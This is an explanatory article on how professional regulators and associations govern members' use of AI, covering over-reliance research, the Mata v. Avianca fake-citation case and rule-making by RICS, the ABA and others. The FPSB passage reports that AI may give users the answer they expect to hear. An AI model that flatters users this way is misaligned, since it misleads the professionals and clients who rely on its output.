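# Guidelines for professionals who use AI: responsibility, disclosure and preventing over-reliance

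## What AI-use guidelines for professionals are

AI-use guidelines for professionals are documents that set out how members of an occupation, such as lawyers, doctors, surveyors or pharmacists, may use artificial intelligence in their work and what they owe clients and patients when they do. Regulators, membership associations, courts and employers write them. Some are binding, and members who ignore them can face a disciplinary panel, but many are only advisory. Most appeared after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone with a web browser could use it to draft a legal brief or a clinical note. They all address the risk that professionals will pass on AI output without noticing that it is wrong.

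### Who governs a profession

People must show a set level of training and knowledge to enter a profession. They then owe duties to clients and the public, and a body with power over their licence or membership can discipline them for falling short. Professions are regulated this way because clients usually cannot judge the work themselves. A patient cannot tell a sound diagnosis from a poor one, and relies on somebody having examined the doctor and being able to stop the doctor practising. Clients have the same difficulty with software, which can write a fluent but false report that looks to them much like a good one.

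Organizations outside government can also set and enforce professional standards. The Financial Planning Standards Board (FPSB), a non-profit body, owns the Certified Financial Planner mark outside the United States and lets planners use it only while they meet its standards. FPSB (2026) describes the credential as a commitment to competence, ethics and putting clients' interests first.

Regulators have the most power over an individual. The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacy in Great Britain, sets standards for education and practice, investigates concerns about pharmacists and acts to protect patients, according to GPhC (2026). In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their umbrella organisation, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), states in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence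 into Clinical Practice* (2024) that boards regulate the doctors who use a tool but have no authority over the tool itself. A board can discipline a doctor who trusted a faulty diagnostic program but cannot take the program off the market. This partly explains why guidelines place most duties on the person using the AI and few on the company selling it.

A membership association represents people in an occupation but cannot take away their right to work. The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA), for example, is a trade union whose membership includes indemnity insurance. A pharmacist who ignores its advice may be unwise but stays on the register. British vets also have a separate regulator, the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), and membership association, the British Veterinary Association (BVA). The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) both regulates and represents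 its members.

A court has authority over whoever appears before it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge penalise a lawyer for an improper filing without waiting for a professional body to act, and normally makes the law firm jointly responsible. An employer can decide which programs staff may use on work computers and dismiss those who break its rules, but it cannot take away a professional licence. The judge, the state bar and the firm's partners could each discipline a lawyer who files an invented citation.

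### Kinds of document

The most general document is the code of conduct, which states a member's duties in all their work, with or without AI. For example, the RICS Rules of Conduct set high-level requirements for surveyors worldwide.

A mandatory standard is more detailed. Its "must" clauses bind members, and a disciplinary panel can consider them when judging their conduct. Surveyors have one for AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), by Pullinger and Rowlands.

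An ethics opinion applies existing rules to a new situation. The Florida Bar issued Opinion 24-1 in January 2024 after its Board of Governors directed a committee to address lawyers' use of generative AI, which produces new content in response to a request. The opinion is advisory, but a lawyer who ignores it risks breaking the binding rule it interprets.

Practice guidance is usually more practical in tone and follows the stages of the work. FPSB's June 2026 guidance note applies eight principles from its existing code of ethics to the six stages of financial planning, from the first client meeting to later reviews (Randall, 2026, *Global CFP body says using AI doesn't change responsibility to clients*).

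These labels are a poor guide to whether a member can safely ignore a document. In April 2026, the pharmacy regulator gave its views on AI the mild label of "position statement". But according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement*, the regulator used it to tell pharmacy teams to use AI in line with its "Standards for pharmacy professionals", which it enforces.

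Employer policy is the level of guidance closest to daily work. It can name approved programs and forbid others, which a national body can rarely do. It can also encourage AI use. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public health system, adopted a policy of minimising barriers to employees' use of AI. In its later *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General found that the department had failed to acknowledge how widely its clinicians used such tools, and warned that the policy might be raising the risk to veterans, as U.S. Medicine reported.

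Many workplaces have no AI policy, or none that staff know of. In a BVA survey of vets, almost half said their workplace had no policy and about one in three did not know whether it had one, leaving roughly a fifth who knew of one, according to Zenopa's *BVA Launches AI Toolkit to Tackle Client Self-Diagnosis* (2026). Professional bodies have begun to supply model policies. The American Medical Association offers one that health care organisations can download and adapt, described in AMA's *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs*.

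### Over-reliance and related terms

Research on how people misjudge machines predates chatbots. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four ways of relating to automation, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises as use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means relying on it too little. Abuse means imposing automation without regard to the people it affects.

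Current work on AI advice keeps the middle pair but renames them. Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A lawyer who rejects everything the AI writes will never over-rely on it, but does not meet this definition and gets nothing from the AI. FSMB's 2024 report warned doctors that relying too much on AI can lead to misdiagnosis and loss of skill, and that appreciating it too little can deny patients better care.

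Professionals can also over-rely on AI by giving it a task it should not have, even when its output is accurate. For example, a program may correctly list the risks of an operation, but FSMB views informed consent as a conversation between doctor and patient, which a list cannot replace.

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People may miss signs of an error, or may believe that the machine is more likely to be right. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface design and how far people must account for their decisions. A professional body has little say over the interface, but it can change accountability. Automation bias is not the only cause of over-reliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating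 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people also rely on a tool to save time and lighten their workload, usually without meaning to hand over responsibility. For example, a busy pharmacist may accept an answer that they only half trust.

The resulting errors take two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose because the program recommended it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the program did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the original definition of automation bias by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which includes both errors and describes people using automated cues as a substitute for "vigilant information seeking and processing".

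Omission errors are hard to write guidelines for. "Check the AI's output" is a sensible instruction against commission errors, but after an omission there may be nothing on the screen to check. If software directs a surveyor to the roof and doesn't mention damp in the cellar, the surveyor can verify every line about the roof and still miss the damp.

A 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error. Participants wrote prescriptions with or without software that issued safety alerts. Compared with no software, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it, and most of the missed errors were serious. Participants also acted on false alerts. Omission errors were somewhat more common overall,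 though the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions. The percentages do not carry over to chatbots that write whole paragraphs, but the experiment shows that the same program can make work safer or more dangerous depending on whether it is right.

A hallucination is false content that an AI model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. The Florida Bar's opinion, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers should take these precautions when using artificial intelligence*, describes hallucinations as "inaccurate answers that sound convincing". A hallucination becomes over-reliance only when somebody accepts it. Deskilling, in which professionals lose their own ability by letting AI do the task, is slower and harder to see. RCVS's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice*, the veterinary regulator's advice to the profession, opens with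 a warning that overreliance can erode clinical skills and judgement.

### How the guidelines began

For lawyers, the turning point was a personal injury claim by Roberto Mata, who sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in that court, so he wrote the response and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. Schwartz had done his research with ChatGPT, which invented several of the cases cited in the response. LoDuca read the text for style but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

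Avianca's lawyers reported in March that they could not find most of the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca filed excerpts of the fake opinions. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of real appeal judges but began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had already searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. At the hearing, Schwartz recalled assuming that the case was unpublished or hard to get, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." This is close to a textbook case of automation bias, because Schwartz had evidence against the case being real and explained it away.

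In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Castel (2023) imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The decision created no new duty specific to AI. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and held that existing rules already gave lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made false statements to the court, including a claim by one of them, LoDuca, that he was on vacation. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done that spring.

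Bar associations likewise concluded that existing professional duties apply to AI. California's state bar was the first to adopt guidelines and Florida's was the second, according to National Law Review's *Florida Joins California in Adopting Ethical Guidelines* (2024). The Florida opinion cites *Mata*. New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania also produced opinions or guidance, and the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*.

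Medicine started work on guidelines earlier, without a scandal to prompt it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) co-hosted a symposium on AI in November 2019 and then set up a taskforce, which concluded that AI was a tool and that guidance should address the duties of the doctors who choose to use it. In April 2024 the federation's delegates adopted the resulting report. The federation's president, Humayun Chaudhry, called the guidelines "some of the first" of their kind for physicians, Law360 reported. The same month, the Oregon Medical Board told the doctors it licenses to guard against complacency and over-reliance on AI, in *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* (2024).

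The idea of AI as a tool that doctors use is already becoming harder to apply. FSMB (2026) announced a new workgroup that will draft recommendations for medical boards, with particular attention to AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. A requirement that doctors review AI output has no effect when no doctor is there to review it.

### Recent guidelines and their shared aims

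The practice has since spread well beyond law and medicine. Four recent examples show the range:

- Surveyors: the RICS standard took effect on 9 March 2026 for all members and regulated firms, and RICS calls it the institution's first global standard on responsible AI use.
- Financial planners: FPSB's note of 24 June 2026 tells planners to keep client data out of public AI tools and, according to Randall, warns that AI may give users the answer they expect to hear.
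- Pharmacists: PDA (2026) published a guidance series on 24 August built on a "Professional-in-the-Loop" approach, in which the pharmacist keeps active oversight of any decision that AI influences.
- Vets: the BVA toolkit of 26 October 2026 contains a policy template, a charter for the waiting room and videos on what to do when a client's AI tool disagrees with the vet, Zenopa reported.

Unlike the others, the vets' toolkit deals in part with AI that clients use. About two-thirds of the vets in BVA's survey had clients who tried to diagnose an animal with AI. The association had already published eight general principles in January (BVA, 2026), and the toolkit added materials that a practice can print and hang on a wall.

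Most of these documents, whatever their form, share three aims. The first is responsibility, which means the professional answers for the work regardless of who or what drafted it. This rests on the assumption that people check more carefully when they will take the blame for errors. But LoDuca signed a declaration under penalty of perjury without opening a single case.

Transparency, the second aim, means telling clients or patients that AI played a part. FPSB wants planners to do this before the engagement begins, if possible, and to explain the limitations, risks and any extra cost. Whether clients can use this information and how it affects their trust are separate questions.

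The third aim is independent judgement. FSMB considers it a breach of professional duty to fail to apply human judgement to AI output, and expects doctors to be able to give a reason whether they follow the AI's advice or depart from it. This is probably the hardest of the three aims to secure with written guidelines, because a doctor can accept the AI's answer and then compose a reason, and the note will look the same as one written by a doctor who thought the case through first.

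## How over-reliance is measured and how large it is

Written records rarely reveal over-reliance, so researchers measure it in experiments where they know the right answer to every case and can see or control what the AI suggests. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that people reject. Asking people how much they trust the AI does not give the same information. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and still have to use it.

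### Counting accepted errors

The simple count can include errors the AI did not cause, such as when a lawyer would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Most researchers therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let the person change theirs. Of the 22 studies covered in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this kind of procedure. Researchers then look at the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because nobody can infer reliance when the two match, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

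In an invented example, a pharmacist makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether two medicines are safe to take together. For each one, the pharmacist answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. The AI is right 80 times and wrong 20.

| Pharmacist's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | They agreed, so reliance is unknown |
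| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | The AI corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | The pharmacist rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | The pharmacist rejected bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | The AI caused a mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | They shared a mistake, so reliance is unknown |

The pharmacist gave the AI's wrong answer in 11 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 55%. But in eight of those 11 cases, the pharmacist had already made the same mistake. In the 12 cases where the pharmacist started out right and the AI was wrong, the pharmacist switched to the AI's answer three times, or 25%. Some researchers divide those three by all 100 decisions and report 3%. All three rates describe the same set of decisions, so an over-reliance rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. Under-reliance rates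 vary in the same way. The pharmacist rejected six of the AI's right answers, which is 7.5% of all 80 right answers but 30% of the 20 that would have corrected a mistake.

The pharmacist also gave 83 right answers with the AI, compared with 72 without it. Accuracy can rise even while the AI causes new mistakes, so a reader who sees only the accuracy figure will miss them.

Real results can mislead in the opposite direction, making over-reliance look more harmful than it was. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which the AI had low confidence. When its suggestion was wrong, 61% of them adopted it. But most of them would have been wrong anyway, since people working alone got only 19.3% of those questions right. Participants with this assistance got 24.6% right, a difference that could easily be chance.

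Studies that do not collect participants' answers before they see the AI's can use a separate group as the baseline. *From Text to Trust* (2025) calculated how often people who never saw the AI's wrong answers gave the same ones. Other studies make no such correction. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counted a trainee doctor's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

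People who give a first answer before seeing the AI's may defend it, or think harder than they would with the AI's answer already on the screen. These experiments may therefore understate over-reliance in offices where the AI drafts and the professional reviews. The method is also better suited to decisions with one right answer. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, much of the recent research used AI that predicts a label, which a person accepts or rejects. It is much less clear how to score a lawyer who keeps half of a ten-page AI draft and rewrites the rest.

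### The mammography experiment

The best-known measurement of over-reliance among professionals predates the current generation of AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. Its ratings were right for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

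| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the advice was good, but all did far worse when it was bad. The very experienced kept about half their accuracy, while the inexperienced kept a quarter. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that put an image in too high a category. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the radiology society that publishes the journal. In the release, Dratsch called it surprising that even these radiologists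 were affected.

Every reading in the experiment came with an AI suggestion, so the results do not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged alone. The fall of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists is the difference between good and bad advice, and does not measure the harm of having AI compared with having none. The figure for the very experienced radiologists comes from only five people and 60 readings.

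Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that no patient's care depended on the answers and that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Sánchez seems right to conclude that the experiment proves radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but gives no estimate of the effect in routine screening.

In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Among the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23.3% when they saw the AI's finding. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes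 from 30 readings, but the results suggest that experience can protect against over-reliance more fully than the mammography results implied.

Another experiment, which Sánchez summarises, tested errors of omission (missed cancers) rather than errors of commission (false alarms). Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample of readers was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

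Some of this over-reliance may have little to do with AI. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, credited either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Pathologists, anchoring and time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can give a false result if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Participants judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged them again with a working AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made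 substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The paper reports this as a 7% automation bias rate, which is close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. Like the pharmacist's 3%, this rate is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong AI estimates that experts accepted must be higher.

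In another 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to fix a mistake, so harmful reversals slightly outnumbered helpful ones. The AI still improved the estimates on average. Without the countdown, the typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The tool would therefore look successful to a hospital that tracked average error, but perhaps not to one that tracked decisions at the 25% line. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 harmful reversals may be ordinary variation, since estimates in this task are known to vary widely.

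These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, but the countdown seems to have made them worse. The overturned answers missed the true percentage by an average of 19.4 points without it and 27.8 points with it, though there were too few cases for the researchers to run a significance test.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency for an initial piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. For numerical estimates, researchers often use a measure called weight of advice:

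weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. In a statistical model of all 560 estimates, the experts' first answers had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. When the experts worked under a countdown, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

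A weight near one half is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. In older research on advice, people moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, which is arguably too little. It is more worrying that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less far, when it was less accurate than their own.

### Evidence from outside medicine

There is less research on other professions, and its results are milder. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases in which the defendant never responds. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check that the debt collector's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement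 and quotes the passages it relied on. They then had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it. To measure over-reliance, the researchers counted cases in which an assisted student followed a wrong recommendation and an unassisted student got the same point right. They found a few such cases for most requirements, but assisted students caught the majority of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from good recommendations outweighed the losses from bad ones. On six of the seven requirements tested, students with the assistant scored slightly higher than the assistant alone, which they could not have done by accepting every recommendation.

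The students worked in favourable conditions, with up to 10 minutes a case, an explicit checklist and a tool designed to make checking easy. They were new to the work, so experienced staff might do better or worse. Human review without AI also missed defects. In one sample of 92 cases, the court had granted every judgment, including six that the researchers found had defects that should have blocked them.

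*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the first randomised field trial of risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend if released before trial. In the 1,891 cases studied, judges who saw the scores followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. Other research found that judges often overrode such tools and that the tools' influence shrank over time. The review concludes that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the 70% includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway, and similar error rates could result from good and bad influences cancelling out.

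In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label with no explanation gave a wrong answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. Both figures include mistakes that people would have made without AI, but a group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes.

Researchers studying auditors have treated under-reliance as the problem. Gies Business (2026) reported on two experiments about auditors' reluctance to use AI-supported advice. In one, researchers asked some auditors to write about their strongest professional skills first, to test whether this made them more willing to accept the advice. A guideline that only warns against trusting AI could increase auditors' reluctance.

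### What raises over-reliance

Inexperience is the risk factor for over-reliance with the most consistent support. It made people easier to mislead in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, and the public did worse than tutors. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants gave the AI's estimates less weight. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced people may also underuse correct advice, so this result does not mean that they are better at telling good advice from bad. Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance either. In one trial that Sánchez describes, wrong advice still misled doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course.

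Pathologists who felt confident in their unaided answers relied on the AI less, but those who felt confident in their AI-assisted answers had relied on it more. A professional's stated confidence in an AI-assisted report is therefore poor evidence that they checked it.

Time pressure probably raises reliance, but the evidence is mixed. On a version of the weight-of-advice scale limited to 0 to 1, the pathologists' average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues cite other research in which people relied on automation less when time was short. A countdown also doesn't closely resemble the pressure of a normal working day, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

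Many guidelines warn that chatbots sound convincing, and some evidence suggests that fluent output increases over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found little such effect. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it and reached the right answer in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance. The explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong, but they did no measurable harm. Sánchez considers fluent language a plausible cause of automation bias in medicine but found no study that had tested this directly.

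The content of an explanation may matter more than its polish. Worledge and colleagues quoted the case papers because earlier research had found that people over-rely less when an explanation gives them evidence they can check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that people without expertise rely on AI more as a task gets harder, and are less likely to over-rely when a mistake, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, would have consequences for them.

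### From the laboratory to practice

Laboratory error rates do not carry over directly to daily work, because the number of errors people accept depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often they fail to reject its errors. Experimenters need many wrong outputs, so they make or choose an AI that fails often. If an experimental tool is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and people accept 60% of its errors, they will accept 18 errors. A better tool in daily use might be wrong in two cases out of 100. Even if professionals have grown careless and accept 80% of its errors, they will accept only 1.6 per 100 cases. But an organisation that handles 50,000 cases a year would still pass on 800 errors, and its staff would have little practice in spotting them.

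Large trials confirm that a good tool can help even if some over-reliance occurs. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. Sánchez cautions that researchers usually design trials to be large enough to detect benefits, but seldom to detect harms.

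The choice of participants and measures is a further problem in most research. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had novice participants and seven used simulated AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 healthcare studies, about 86% of which reported positive results. Most of these studies measured short-term task performance, often in controlled settings, and relatively few measured patient outcomes.

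It is hard to tell whether laboratory studies overstate or understate over-reliance at work. Participants may take less care than they would with a real patient, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, which would inflate the rates. They may also have more time than they would at work, as the law students did, which would lower them. Differences between groups are probably more likely to hold at work than the rates themselves. A professional body can reasonably conclude that trainees need closer supervision than senior colleagues when they use AI, but not that trainees will err in four out of five cases where the AI is wrong.

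## Choosing the kind of rule and getting it adopted

A professional body that wants to govern its members' use of AI must first decide what kind of document to write: new binding rules, an interpretation of members' existing duties, or advice. The choice affects how long the work takes, whom the body needs to consult, and what happens to members who ignore the document.

New rules can require steps that no general duty mentions, such as keeping a list of the AI systems a firm uses. They also give a disciplinary panel something definite to check, such as whether that list exists. But new rules take a long time to write and agree on, and members may fill in the required forms without thinking any harder about the AI's output. A rule that describes current technology too closely can also be out of date before it takes effect.

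Interpreting existing duties is quicker than writing new rules, because the duties are already in force. A lawyer's duty not to mislead a court, for example, also applies when the lawyer uses a chatbot. Interpretation fails when the existing duty is too general to settle what a professional should do. A duty of competence doesn't specify how closely a lawyer should read an AI summary of a 40-page contract.

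Advice is the easiest to publish and revise, and an association without disciplinary powers may have no other option. Members can ignore it, but it can also become a standard they are judged by, without the scrutiny a formal standard would receive. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, published a note on generative AI in January 2024 and revised it in November 2025. The note is not formal guidance under the rulebook of the barristers' regulator, but Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects it to be relevant to any assessment of how a barrister used AI.

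### The surveyors' binding standard

RICS chose binding rules. During 2024 and 2025 it convened an expert working group co-chaired by Sophia Adams-Bhatti, an independent specialist in AI policy, and Chris de Gruben, a chartered surveyor. The other members included a barrister and surveyors from several firms. RICS also ran an informal survey of its members in September 2024, which revealed uneven knowledge of AI and concerns about transparency. According to RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), its account of how it settled the text, the survey led to clearer wording.

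RICS put a full draft out for public comment from 4 March to 29 April 2025 and received 71 responses, nearly all from individuals. Most respondents (86%) found the requirements clear, but only 61% thought them realistic and 64% said they could adopt the standard. Estimates of the time needed to comply ranged from 21 hours to 24 months, with three to six months the most common. RICS saw "broad consensus across the membership" in the results. That reading is generous, because the respondents were few and self-selected, and more than a third of them did not agree that the draft was achievable.

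The working group accepted some of their objections and rejected others:

| What respondents raised | What RICS did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording AI uses that have no material impact burdens small firms | Dropped that duty | Records exist to support responsible use, not audits |
| "Materially impact" needs a definition | Added an explanation and examples | Members will often have to use judgement, so the wording should stay flexible |
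| Existing sign-off rules for valuations should be enough | Added a similar sign-off to the AI standard | The surveyor who signs becomes better informed and more involved |
| A disclaimer on AI-generated content should be enough | Refused | All clients should receive human judgement, not only those who reject the disclaimer |
| Outside auditors should check AI systems | Left this to each firm | The cost would put firms off using AI |
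| Measures should depend on the risk of each tool | Refused | This would be too subjective to regulate effectively |
| Reviews could follow each tool's risk instead of being quarterly | Kept quarterly reviews | AI develops quickly |

The first change in the table removed a good deal of paperwork. The draft required members to record their conclusion even when their use of AI could not materially affect the service, as Kingsley Napley's *RICS shines its spotlight on the use of AI* (2025) explained during the consultation. A surveyor who used a chatbot to tidy up an email might have had to write down why this didn't materially affect the service. RICS also removed a duty to consider possible weaknesses in a system's algorithms, which few surveyors could have assessed.

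RICS's refusal to grade requirements by risk is more debatable. A binding rule needs a minimum that a panel can enforce, and members allowed to classify a tool as low-risk could use that to avoid the work. But the standard applies only to AI output with a material impact on the service, and members judge that themselves. The rules therefore still rely on subjective judgement, but concentrate it in one decision. Members must record their reasons only when they find that the impact is material. This reduces paperwork, but it also means that a member who wrongly finds no material impact leaves no record.

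One respondent suggested instead using ISO 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. The working group had not obtained a copy because the publisher charges for access. That is a weak reason to reject a standard without reading it, but a body that disciplines its members has good reason not to bind them to rules they would have to pay to read.

RICS published the final version on 10 September 2025 (Cusack and Everett, *A new era for surveyors*, 2025). It took effect six months later, on 9 March 2026. Six months was the upper end of the most common estimate in the consultation. RICS standards may contain "should" clauses as well as binding "must" clauses. The "should" clauses recommend good practice but allow alternatives that work at least as well. Pullinger and Rowlands wrote nearly all the requirements on AI as "must" clauses.

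RICS expects judges, as well as its own disciplinary panels, to take the standard into account. A client who sues over a faulty survey could therefore point to a missing record about the AI, even if RICS never opened a case.

### Applying the duties lawyers already have

The American Bar Association (ABA) interpreted its existing rules. It has no power over lawyers' licences, but it publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt into their own binding rules. In Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, its ethics committee explained what the relevant Model Rules mean for generative AI. Competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot do, and keep that understanding current. Candour towards a court requires them to review AI output before they file it. The rules on supervision require managers to set clear policies and see that staff follow them.

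Interpreting an existing rule can produce quite specific answers. Business Law Today reports that, under the current fee rule, lawyers may not charge a client for time spent learning an AI tool they will use for clients generally, but may charge if the client asked for that particular tool. The ABA did not have to amend the rule to reach this result. However, an interpretive document covers only the problems its drafters notice. Keith Fisher, who wrote the Business Law Today article, points out that the ABA opinion does not discuss bias in AI used to screen job applicants at law firms, which he connects to another Model Rule.

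The ABA's Opinion 512 binds nobody by itself, but it matters because a state bar that has to interpret a similar rule can adopt its reasoning. Florida had already issued its own opinion, which the ABA committee cited. It is hard to tell how much Opinion 512 influenced later state documents, since committees that interpret similar rules are likely to reach similar conclusions anyway.

The Bar Standards Board (2026), which regulates barristers in England and Wales, also chose to interpret its existing rules. Its guidance, published on 18 May after recent cases of misuse and the judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, explains how the duties in its handbook apply to AI. *The BSB's new AI guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer West, says the guidance creates no separate AI rulebook. It adds that the Board now expects competence even from barristers who never use AI.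 The regulator asks them to recognise that clients, solicitors and opponents may be using it.

The guidance also warns barristers to treat AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, as high-risk and to approach them with "absolute caution", according to *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026). Few barristers would have inferred this from a general duty of competence. When guidance goes this far beyond the wording of a duty, it creates a new expectation without the consultation that a new rule would normally involve, so the professional body should give members time to meet it.

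### Whether existing duties are enough

In 2026, lawyers in England and Wales argued over whether they need specific rules for preparing court documents with AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, had set up a working group to consider the question in January 2025, according to HFW's *The use of AI in preparing court documents*. It consulted from February to April 2026.

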